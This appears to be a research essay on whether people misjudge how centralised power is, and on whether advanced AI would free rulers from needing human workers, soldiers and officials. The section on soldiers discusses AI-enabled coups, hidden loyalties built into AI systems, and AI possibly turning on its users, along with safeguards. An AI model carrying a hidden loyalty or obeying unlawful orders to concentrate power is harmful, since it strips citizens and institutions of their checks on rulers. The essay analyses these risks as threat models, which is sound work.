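People make the same mistake about domestic opponents. Jervis cites a book on industrial conflict which found that unions and managers both tend to believe, wrongly, that headquarters controls the other side. He also cites a study of Congress in which House Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. The congressional example is unusually good evidence because the two perceptions can't both be right, whatever the parties' actual discipline.

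Observers make a related error when they mistake one office for a whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, who was in the minority that favoured doing so. States that asked German diplomats about Nazi foreign policy had a similar problem, since many of them did not know Hitler's plans or disliked them.

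Jervis uses "centralisation" to mean how united an actor is, while Schubert uses it to mean how much power an actor has over others. Someone could think the US government more united than it is and still underestimate what it could do to a company. But unity and power are connected, because a divided government is easier to resist, as the steel companies found in 1952. An observer who misses the divisions will overestimate the government's power. Officials can make the same mistake about the weaker side, and will overestimate AI companies if they imagine that the companies form a disciplined bloc.

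Jervis also thought that when others behave as an actor wants, the actor tends to overestimate its own part in the result, so claims of hidden influence may be exaggerated. When the new Bolshevik government in Russia changed some of its policies, American representatives who had protested against them felt that this was largely their doing. They knew much more about their own protests than about the other influences on the decision. An official may similarly take credit for a company's decision to delay a product when the company had other reasons. The stronger party's testimony is therefore poor evidence that a weaker one was anticipating its reaction.

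This evidence has the same weakness the commenters found in Schubert's post. Jervis took his cases from historians and earlier studies, choosing them to illustrate his hypotheses. They show that the error happens, and the congressional example suggests it is common in at least one setting, but they do not show how often people make it or how large it is.

The MIT notes also ask students whether misperceptions like these could have non-psychological causes. Deception is an obvious candidate, and it can make power look either less or more centralised than it is. A commenter on Schubert's essay suggested that people who are centralising power may have strong incentives to hide it, act through proxies or disguise it as decentralised. A ruler with few reliable troops has the opposite incentive, and may hold a large parade to look more powerful.

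### Experiments on conspiracies and control

Believing a conspiracy theory is an extreme form of seeing power as centralised. The believer thinks a small, hidden and remarkably competent group controls events that other people attribute to chance or to many separate decisions.

Psychologists have tested whether such beliefs come partly from a general tendency to see actions as deliberate, which Rosset (2008) named the intentionality bias. Rosset found that people took longer to judge an action unintentional than intentional, as if they first assumed intention and then corrected themselves. One later attempt to replicate these studies did not get the same results.

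Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, gave 102 psychology students twelve sentences that could describe either a deliberate act or an accident, such as "She kicked the dog". The students wrote down what they imagined, then said whether the act was deliberate. They also rated how true they thought fifteen general conspiracist statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 86 students with usable answers, those who imagined more deliberate acts agreed slightly more with the conspiracist statements. The correlation was 0.22, so one measure accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

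A further study, of 86 native English speakers, found a similarly weak relationship (standardised regression coefficient 0.19). How readily people attributed human qualities to animals and objects was a much better predictor (0.62). Brotherton and French had expected the two predictors to be related, but found no significant correlation. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), a review of research on biased thinking in delusions and conspiracy theories, notes that some studies find no link between conspiracy beliefs and the intentionality bias itself.

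These results are correlations, so believing in conspiracies may lead people to see acts as deliberate, rather than the other way round. The studies help to explain why some people see more hidden control than others do, but they provide very little evidence about whether most people see too much. The 86 students read about 62% of the sentences as describing deliberate acts, but the acts were imaginary, such as a woman kicking a dog, so there was no correct answer to compare this with. Their average rating of the conspiracist statements was 2.9, almost exactly "not sure".

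Compensatory control theory would matter more for Schubert's argument if it were right. According to this theory, people who feel they have lost control of their lives make up for it by believing that someone or something else is in charge. A crisis takes control away from many people at once. If they responded this way, they would exaggerate central power just when Schubert thinks they can see it best.

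Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild applied the theory to enemies in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010). In their first study, they reminded people of hazards in the outside world. In response, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to an enemy. People who generally felt in control did not, Sullivan explained in Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*.

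Later researchers have mostly failed to find such an effect on conspiracy beliefs. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online studies. In the first, some participants described an event over which they had no control, others described one they had controlled completely, and the rest described the previous night's dinner. Everyone then rated conspiracist statements from 1 to 7. After exclusions there were 272 participants, with these average ratings:

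| What participants wrote about | Average belief in conspiracies (1–7) |
|---|---|
| An event they could not control | 3.66 |
| An event they controlled completely | 3.84 |
| Dinner | 3.99 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and they ran opposite to what the theory predicts. People who wrote about lacking control did report feeling less of it, so the task had worked in that respect. None of the other five studies found an effect either. The first three could reliably detect only effects of roughly the average size in psychology, so they may have missed a smaller one.

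People who generally felt less control over their lives believed in conspiracies more. The correlation between sense of control and belief was −0.24 in the first study and −0.22 in the second. But the belief could be what causes the feeling, since anyone who thinks a secret group runs the world has good reason to feel that they control little.

Seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder on beliefs of this kind, including conspiracy beliefs, also failed to find the predicted effects, according to Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*. In a direct replication of an earlier experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues found that threatening people's sense of control did not make them believe more in a controlling God. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* adds that Americans with a lower general sense of control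 over their lives did believe more in such a God, but Dutch people did not.

Summaries of the research on threatened control and conspiracy beliefs differ slightly. Bukowski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small, non-significant effect. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* describes a meta-analysis that found a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and none on conspiracist thinking in general. On either account, threatened control is not a powerful cause of exaggerated beliefs about who is in charge.

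The theory may still hold outside the laboratory, because the experiments may have tested it poorly. Bukowski and colleagues examined more than a thousand of the memories that participants in such experiments had written down, and found that memories of having control and memories of lacking it also differed in how emotional they were and what part of life they concerned. The experimenters may therefore have been changing several things at once. Writing a few lines about a situation that got out of hand is also a weak substitute for living through an epidemic or an invasion.

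Belief in hidden influence also isn't always a symptom of bias. Stojanov and colleagues distinguish conspiracy theories from plausible suspicions of corruption, for example that Amsterdam councillors took money from the companies that built a metro line. Schubert's claim is even further from a conspiracy theory. A company can hold back because it expects officials to object, and this requires no plot, secret group or unusual competence.

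### Presidents who cannot simply give orders

Schubert's essay includes a picture captioned "The President of the United States is very powerful, actually." Many people who study the presidency would disagree, or would at least say that it depends on what the president is trying to do.

Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidents seldom get results by giving orders alone. Members of Congress, officials and governors have their own powers and answer to other people, so a president has to persuade them that what he wants is also in their interest. Neustadt quoted Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a general, would sit at the president's desk telling people to do this and do that, and nothing would happen.

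Neustadt examined three occasions on which a president relied on command: Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, his seizure of the steel mills, and Eisenhower's use of troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock in 1957. People carried out those orders, at least at first, but Neustadt thought the conditions were unusual. The president had made it clear that the order was his own and exactly what he wanted, the order was public, and the people who received it could obey and accepted his right to give it. Neustadt regarded such orders as a painful last resort after persuasion had failed, much as Bachrach and Baratz regarded sanctions.

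The political scientist Brendan Nyhan calls the opposite view the Green Lantern theory of the presidency, the belief that a president can achieve any goal if he tries hard enough or uses the right tactics. Green Lantern is a comic-book hero whose ring is as powerful as his will. Nyhan began mocking the belief in 2009, taking the joke from the writer Matthew Yglesias, who had used it against hawkish views of American foreign policy. In one version, a president who communicated as well as Ronald Reagan would win over the public, and in another, a president who worked on Congress as hard as Lyndon Johnson would get his bills passed.

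People who believe in the Green Lantern theory are hard to dissuade because they can blame every defeat on a lack of effort. They mistake inability for unwillingness, which is the opposite of the mistake made by people who think ideology has no effect. Schubert's explanation of restraint carries some risk of encouraging the Green Lantern mistake. If governments hold back largely because of their ideals, it is tempting to assume that whenever a government fails to control a company, it did not really want to.

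Neustadt and Nyhan, though, were mainly discussing what a president can get out of Congress and the rest of the executive in fairly ordinary politics. A president who is weak in that sense may still head a very strong state, so they don't directly answer Schubert.

Neustadt's theory includes a version of anticipated reactions. He thought a president's influence depends heavily on his reputation in Washington, because people decide how to treat him by guessing how skilfully and firmly he will use his advantages.

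### Which way the errors net out, and for whom

None of the experiments and cases above measured whether people, on balance, overestimate or underestimate how centralised power is. Measuring that would require knowing how centralised power really is. Jervis remarked in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that the best available measure of objective reality is how later scholars perceive it. That is little help here, because the sociologists and political scientists who studied power in American towns reached opposite conclusions.

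Wealth is easier to measure than power, but how much people seem to underestimate its concentration still depends on how researchers ask. In a survey that the psychologists Michael Norton and Dan Ariely published in 2011, over 5,000 Americans estimated what share of the country's wealth each fifth of the population owned. On average they thought the richest fifth owned about 59%, when the true figure was about 84%. Kimmo Eriksson and Brent Simpson then asked people for the average household wealth in each fifth instead, and the answers implied a much more unequal country. Underestimating how concentrated wealth is also differs from underestimating how centralised power is, since a country's richest people may be no better able to resist its government than anyone else.

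Lay people may well overrate what a president can do alone and underrate what the government can do when its branches agree. These errors would not cancel out, because they concern different powers. The same voter could blame the president for petrol prices and be surprised to learn that the government once stopped all civilian car production in eleven weeks. The experiments are weak evidence of how common either error is, because the participants were students and online workers answering questions about secret plots.

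Specialists are not necessarily more accurate. Jervis describes a study in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous material than beginners did, though he notes that nobody could say which group saw it correctly. In another study, executives from sales, accounting and production read the same information about a company, and their recommendations for the whole company largely reflected their own departments. Likewise, a scholar who studies congressional vetoes may be too quick to expect a veto, and one who studies emergency powers may overestimate them. In 2016 Schubert thought that people who worry about human extinction might share the general sleepwalk bias, or might have considered these questions for so long that they had overcome it or even overcorrected.

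People inside an institution see its confusion every day, so by Jervis's reasoning they should be less inclined than outsiders to overestimate its unity. *preception and misperception in IP* (Yuqi, 2021), a set of reading notes on his 1976 book, lists the special case that countries outside an alliance are more likely than its members to overestimate how united it is. Hostile blocs also tend to overestimate each other's unity. An official at the commerce department may therefore think the government is a muddle and the AI companies are well organised, while an executive at one of those companies thinks the reverse. The executive may also mistake the few officials she talks to for the whole government, which would make her overconfident if they happen to be friendly.

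Insiders can overrate their own influence too. *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow's study of the Cuban missile crisis, uses as an epigraph a passage in which Alexis de Tocqueville presumed that politicians and the men of letters who write about politics were equally deceived. He wrote that the writers always look for general causes, while the politicians, who live among disconnected daily facts, imagine that "the wires they pull are the same as those that move the world".

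Someone who reads only Schubert's essay might reasonably raise their estimate of how centralised power is, and someone who reads only Jervis might lower it. Either correction is risky without some idea of how large the opposite error is, and someone who has already corrected for a bias may make their estimate less accurate by correcting for it again.

Researchers can use forecasts to measure the error without measuring power itself. Suppose people give governments, on average, a 50% chance of getting their way in each of 200 upcoming disputes, and governments win 130 of them, or 65%. Those people have underestimated central power by 15 percentage points. Comparing forecasts by voters, scholars, officials and company executives would show which groups underestimate central power and which overestimate it. As with a sample of crises, researchers would have to choose the disputes by a rule fixed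 in advance, and they would still miss the cases in which a weaker actor quietly gave way.

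## Whether rulers with advanced AI would still need other people

Schubert's essay is about the power governments already have, and it leaves open whether advanced AI would give them more. The main argument that it would is that AI could replace the people rulers depend on. A ruler needs other people to produce the wealth he taxes, carry out his orders and know things he doesn't. Because they can withhold their help, he has to offer something in return, such as money, public services or a say in what he does. If AI systems could do the same work, he could keep what he now gives away. Stead and Hobbs call this "human redundancy" and list it among the ways extreme power concentration could become entrenched. People with nothing to withhold would find it hard to regain power by bargaining.

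### The price of support

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, describes this exchange in what it calls selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the winning coalition, the group whose support he needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is about half the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and then to control as much money as they can.

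*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. In it, a country has 1,000 citizens, all in the selectorate, and a ruler with revenue of 2,000. He can spend 200 on clean water for everyone, which is worth 1 to each citizen, or pay his supporters privately.

A challenger to the ruler will offer to spend the whole budget, with 200 going on water and 1,800 on payments to his own coalition. But he can't commit in advance to who will be in that coalition. If he needs 10 supporters, each place is worth 180, but a citizen has only a 1% chance of getting one, so that chance is worth 1.8 to her. The water is worth another 1, which brings the offer to 2.8. If he needs 500 supporters, each place is worth 3.6 and she has a 50% chance of getting one, so the offer, including the water, is again worth 2.8.

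The ruler has to match this offer only for the people already in his coalition. If there are 10 of them, the cheapest way is to pay each 2.8 and leave everyone without clean water. If there are 500, providing water is cheaper, because it costs 200 but saves him 500 by reducing the payment to each supporter from 2.8 to 1.8.

| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ruler provide clean water? | No | Yes |
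| Payment to each supporter | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Total cost of staying in office | 28 | 1,100 |
| What the ruler keeps | 1,972 | 900 |
| Benefit to each citizen outside the coalition | 0 | 1 |

Supporters are equally well off in both countries, but the ruler with the small coalition keeps more than twice as much, and 990 people get nothing from him. Supporters cost even less when there are more people who could replace them. If the selectorate doubled to 2,000, each member of a coalition of 10 would have half the chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, and the ruler could keep all ten loyal for a total of 19 instead of 28.

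If AI did the work of 490 of the 500 supporters, and the ruler then needed only the other 10, the cost of staying in office would fall from 1,100 to 28 while his revenue stayed the same. The 490 would lose their payments, and everyone would lose the water except any supporters who could buy their own.

AI may not shrink the coalition in this way. In a democracy the coalition is large because the law requires leaders to win elections, and automating the tax office doesn't change how many votes a president needs. AI would shrink his coalition only if it helped him ignore or rig an election, and whether he could do that depends mostly on soldiers and officials.

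In the model, supporters are also interchangeable, which is why their support is so cheap. But the few people a ruler still needed might be the engineers who maintain his AI systems or the executives of the company that supplies them, and he might be unable to replace these people. Anyone who could switch off the whole administration could demand much more than 2.8. AI would then make most people's support worthless, but the ruler might not gain much because he would have to pay the remaining few so highly.

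Coalition size may also matter less than the theory implies. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated its effects on dozens of outcomes, from public spending to life expectancy. Their measure of coalition size was closely correlated with democracy, so they tried to separate the two statistically. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that this method attributed every effect the two shared to coalition size, as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy in the ordinary way, 28 of the 70 estimates lost statistical significance and another 5 changed direction. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had claimed that people in the countries with the largest coalitions live almost 13.5 years longer than people in those with the smallest. Clarke and Stone considered this estimate more than four times too large.

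In a reply whose abstract appears on ScienceGate, Morrow and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts how much governments provide in public goods and private benefits. The dispute matters for AI because democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways besides the number of supporters a leader needs. If courts, newspapers or the habits of civil servants do much to protect ordinary people, a leader who needed fewer supporters might still have to treat everyone else reasonably well, at least until those protections weakened too.

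### Taxes, work and oil

In the simple model, the ruler has 2,000 to spend no matter how he treats his people. Most governments, however, depend on their people for revenue. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) adds this dependence to the theory. Freedoms such as a free press and the right to assemble make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. A ruler who lives off taxes therefore has more reason to accept that risk than one who lives off oil or foreign aid.

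Suppose a crackdown on newspapers and meetings would reduce what citizens produce by 20%. A government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on their work would lose 18% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% from those taxes would lose 2%. Income from AI could make repression cheap, as oil income does, by reducing the share of revenue that comes from taxing citizens' work.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their version of the theory on data from most countries, mainly from the 1960s to the 1990s. They looked at governments facing growing unrest, where events such as riots, strikes and demonstrations had become more common over the previous five years. In the countries with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income equal to 10% of GDP was followed five years later by a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in freedoms and transparency. The extra income made no significant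 difference in the countries with the largest coalitions.

The effects were modest. Where coalitions were relatively small, the same amount of oil income reduced their size by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures are crude. General strikes, for example, count as a sign of both a revolutionary threat and freedom of assembly, though the results were similar when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used a standard index of civil liberties instead. Oil was also associated with fewer freedoms where unrest was falling, which the theory had not predicted.

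Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the comparison with oil to AI. They think that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools, roads and honest courts partly because these make citizens more productive. Once AI produces most of the wealth, that reason disappears. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answer that this demand doesn't give the government a reason to pay for schools.

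In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger for AI than for oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if rich countries began to draw as large a share of their revenue from AI companies as oil states draw from oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas taxes on companies supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

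But Norway's example suggests that oil doesn't always make governments neglect people. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the best off in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This matches the finding about large coalitions.

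Oman is a harder case for the theory because it had no democracy to protect its people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to credible threats of revolt, which led Oman's sultan to spend money on his people to keep them quiet.

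If Eibl and Hertog are right, a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still look after them because he fears them. Drago and Laine accept this but expect advanced AI to remove that fear, because governments could spot almost any threat early and use cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed uprising. Their argument about rulers no longer needing people's work therefore depends heavily on a separate argument about rulers being able to suppress revolt.

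Other researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over a much longer period than most earlier studies, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the curse appeared only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits that foreign companies had been taking.

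The reply suggests that AI's effect on power depends on who receives the income. Companies now earn most of the money from AI. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing a few of them would depend on those companies instead of on millions of workers, and the companies could threaten to move or withhold their services. Ordinary people would lose power, so power would be more concentrated, but it would not necessarily be more centralised in the government, because much of it might go to company owners. If the government owned the AI systems, as most oil states own their oil, it would gain power relative to everyone else.

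Voters could also pass laws to share out the gains before they lost their leverage. 80,000 Hours lists this among the main reasons power might stay dispersed, because the electorate, the media and civil society in a democracy have some power now and will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening. Retired people already do well without working. They pay relatively little tax on earnings and receive a great deal of public money, largely because they vote. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. This is a real constraint, but rich countries have competed for investment for decades while still spending heavily on pensions and health care. A more serious worry is enforcement, since voters' control over an AI-rich government would depend on whether it still obeyed the courts and left office when it lost.

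### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, makes a broader version of the argument about work. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Workers can strike, shoppers can buy something else, and officials can object. Nobody designed these forms of influence as safeguards, and they can disappear without anyone attacking them.

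A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and a rival that refuses loses customers. A ministry does the same to save money. Each decision may be sensible, but together they mean that companies and governments need most people less and less. The effects can also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on persuading governments to leave them alone, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to refuse. Nobody needs to seize power for this to happen, so there may be no event for voters to react to.

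Kulveit and his co-authors don't expect the winners of this process to stay in charge for ever, because executives and ministers who hand over more of their decisions to AI systems may eventually lose control too. On that account, AI would take power from most people without centralising it in any human ruler, so *Gradual Disempowerment* supports a claim about governments less strongly than it first appears to.

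The argument also holds only if AI replaces people almost completely. Suppose machines can do everything at a port except repair the cranes. The dockers have lost their leverage, but the repair crew can now stop the whole port and may be able to bargain for much higher pay. As long as some essential work needs humans, those who do it keep some power, and may even gain some. How long this would last is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but the survey's date for when AI could automate every occupation was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended a lot on how the question was worded.

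A few repair crews are also a poor substitute for a whole workforce, because they can bargain for themselves but have little reason to bargain for the dockers. In the selectorate model, a ruler would much rather satisfy 10 crane engineers than 500 dockers, unless the engineers demanded a great deal.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who no longer needs people's work may still have to fear their resistance, and overcoming resistance has always required other people's help. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein, shortly after he became president of Iraq in 1979, announced that he had discovered a plot, which he had probably invented. He named 68 supposed members at a meeting, and armed guards led away those who were reluctant to go. The government later executed 22 of the 68, and the men he had not named cheered. Saddam needed the guards to remove so many of his most important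 supporters in an afternoon.

Needing the cooperation of many people limits a leader's power, even if each of them will probably obey. Suppose a president orders the army to overturn an election, and the plan fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12%. Suppose instead that copies of a single AI system replace the commanders, and that the system also has a 10% chance of refusing. The copies all behave alike, so the president's chance of success rises to 90%.

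Real commanders watch each other, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true difference is smaller than it would be if they decided independently. Even so, in South Korea in 2024, soldiers and police who carried out the president's orders half-heartedly helped the National Assembly to meet and end martial law.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove a check on power, because a small group would no longer need to persuade soldiers and officials to cooperate. They described three main dangers. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally rather than the law. Someone building the systems could give them a loyalty hidden from later users. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons development or hacking.

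An army of obedient machines would strengthen the state no matter who commanded the machines, but whether a small group captured that power would depend on whose orders they followed.

Rulers also depend on civilian officials, who can resign, talk to a journalist or work slowly if they disagree with an order. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that anyone running a large project has to convince the staff that it is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce could give an order without first finding out whether thousands of people would accept it.

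AI could let a ruler enforce orders in ordinary times that people would otherwise accept only in an emergency. A ruler who can force at most 10% of people to comply could impose a stay-at-home order only during an epidemic, because at other times 40% would resist. If AI raised his capacity to 50%, he could enforce the order at any time, without persuading anyone that there was an emergency.

However, enforcement is limited by its weakest step. A ruler has to find the people who resist and then punish or restrain them. If AI could identify every resister but the police could detain only 10% of the population, better identification would not let him detain more. Software could help him act against more people only through penalties that need no police, such as freezing a bank account or cancelling a travel permit. These would work well against office workers with mortgages, but less well against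 a crowd that had already occupied a government building. To remove the crowd, he would need soldiers or machines that could replace them.

Another objection is that AI may not reliably pursue the goals its users intend. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of this could deter people from using AI to seize power, since the system might turn on them. A careful leader would have good reason to hesitate, but rulers have often relied on forces that might turn on them. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because men without local families or allies seemed more likely to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks took over the country. A ruler who was losing power, or who thought a rival was about to act, might gamble on an AI system that he didn't fully trust. If the gamble failed, the public wouldn't necessarily get its power back.

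Developers can also train AI systems to do more than obey. 80,000 Hours recommends training them to follow the law and checking them for hidden loyalties. A system that refused 99% of unlawful orders would be a stronger check than the 20 commanders in the example, who together would stop the president 88% of the time. Much would therefore depend on how developers trained the systems before anyone wanted to misuse them, and on whether a leader could have them retrained afterwards. A supplier may also object to some military uses of its AI, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US Department of War.

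### What the centre cannot know

Rulers have also shared power because they know too little to run everything themselves. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) made the classic version of this argument against central economic planning. Hayek accepted that a planner could gather scientific knowledge by appointing experts, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. This knowledge changes constantly, and the people who have it can't easily put it into a report.

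Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without sending it to anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. He was writing about efficiency, but his argument also helps explain why rulers delegate. A minister who took over the shipping lines would soon need the shippers back because they know how to run them. Similarly, the German chancellor's office took control of negotiations in the euro crisis and then had to bring in the ministries that understood them.

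In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig write that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn know-how that used to exist only in one person's head into data that someone else can own and copy, and it can process far more information than any human planner. Both changes make it more attractive to make decisions at headquarters.

The logic comes from an economic theory of ownership. People work harder to improve an asset when they control it, because otherwise whoever does control it can demand part of the gain. For example, the manager of a shop that makes a profit of 100 could raise this to 120 by getting to know the neighbourhood, but the effort would cost her 12. If a chain owns the shop, it will bargain for half of the extra 20, leaving her with only 10, so she won't make the effort. If she owns the shop, she keeps the whole 20 and does.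 After subtracting the cost of her effort, the shop is worth 108 if she owns it and 100 if the chain does, so it makes sense for her to own it.

Now suppose an AI system can use sales records and cameras to learn most of what she would have learned. It raises profit by 20, as she would have, but costs only 5. The chain can make 115 without her effort, so it makes sense for the chain to own the shop. The manager is as capable as before, but she has lost her independence because the chain no longer has to give her control to benefit from local knowledge.

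The result could be the opposite if the manager had the same AI. An independent shopkeeper who could analyse sales as well as a national chain does would no longer have one of the main disadvantages of being small. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's conclusion therefore depends partly on whether large organisations have better access to data and computing power than small ones. Their conclusion is also about the ownership of businesses, and a government would gain the same advantage over companies only if it could get their data.

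People also have reasons to hide what they know. During the Second World War, American officials gave the top priority rating to so many contracts that it no longer showed which were most urgent. A faster computer would not have corrected the ratings. A manager who realises that a system is learning to replace her may stop recording her best ideas, and people who fear their government will tell it what it wants to hear in surveys. AI may avoid some of these problems by observing what people do instead of asking them, but a ruler who punishes bad news will still find it hard to get an honest account of his policies.

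### Knowing who will protest

Autocrats particularly want to know who opposes them, and the most direct evidence about AI and political control concerns this problem. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China during the 2010s. They combined nearly three million government procurement contracts with news-based records of over 9,000 episodes of unrest to test whether local governments bought more of the technology after unrest and whether it worked.

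Local governments did buy more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Measuring whether it reduced unrest was harder, because the places that bought the most were often those expecting trouble. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day than in heavy rain, and local officials can't control the weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had bought little. The suppliers benefited too, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers.

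The comparison is fairly good evidence that the technology reduced visible protests. But the records of unrest came from news reports, so recorded unrest would also fall if local governments that bought cameras became better at suppressing news. The study also can't show that AI made police unnecessary, because in the 2010s officers still had to go and find the protesters that cameras recognised.

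In a study of Chinese counties, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) found that digital surveillance was associated with more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, but fewer public goods. This fits the idea that a government that can identify its opponents no longer has to win over everyone else. In Oman, by contrast, the ruler's fear of revolt led to better services for the whole population.

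A later paper by Beraja and his co-authors, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the same time. These are correlations, and a government already planning a crackdown would have had an obvious reason to buy the equipment.

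In November 2022, crowds in several large Chinese cities protested against the country's strict Covid rules, even though China's population was one of the most closely watched in the world. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it. Still, the protests suggest that the surveillance of the time was much better at finding people after a protest than at preventing one that many people wanted to join.

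### Citizens with the same tools

AI can also help people keep rulers in check. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes AI as enhancing the power of whoever uses it, whatever their aims. One of its examples is an American programme that pays contractors to use AI to reject requests for medical treatment the government considers wasteful. Schneier and Sanders point out that officials could just as easily use AI to approve necessary treatment faster. In either case, central policy would be applied to patients with less human discretion.

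The more hopeful examples involve legislatures. By the end of 2024, a fifth of American state legislators' staff reported using AI, and another two-fifths were considering it. A legislator with few staff often relies on lobbyists to draft bills, or on party leaders to explain them. AI could give her some of that expertise directly. Organisations in Europe and Japan are also using AI to collect the views of large numbers of citizens, and the Scottish Parliament is paying to develop tools for public deliberation.

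These uses could make a legislature much better at supervising a government. Much of an executive's advantage over a parliament comes from employing far more people who know the details, and AI might narrow this gap even while making the executive stronger in absolute terms. But citizens and legislators need access to systems nearly as good as the government's, so 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the most capable ones with Congress and independent auditors when it isn't safe to release them widely.

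Better information and organisation also have limits. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, a threatened ruler wants to remove the freedoms that help people organise, and he does so most readily when he doesn't depend on their work. AI tools for citizens are therefore least likely to be taken away in countries where the government still needs its people or obeys its courts. If a president declared martial law, these tools could help members of an assembly find each other and agree on what to do, but the members would still have to get past any guards outside the building.

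## Whether the best AI would stay in few hands

Citizens and legislators can use AI to check a ruler only if their systems are nearly as good as his, which depends on how widely the best AI spreads. George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article from October 1945. He wrote that the most urgent question about the new bomb was how difficult it was to make. He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, whereas when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle would have weakened states against their citizens and great powers against small countries, though it might also have plunged everyone back into barbarism.

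Orwell expected exceptions to his rule, and they are easy to find. He counted the longbow as a democratic weapon, but the medieval English kings who relied on it were not democrats. A ruler can also confiscate cheap weapons. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had almost finished unifying Japan, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears and guns.

The rule is also hard to apply to AI because AI doesn't have a single price. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, running the finished model takes far fewer, and copying the file costs almost nothing. AI could therefore be expensive to build, like a battleship, but cheap to use, like a rifle.

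### Chips and the limits of cheapness

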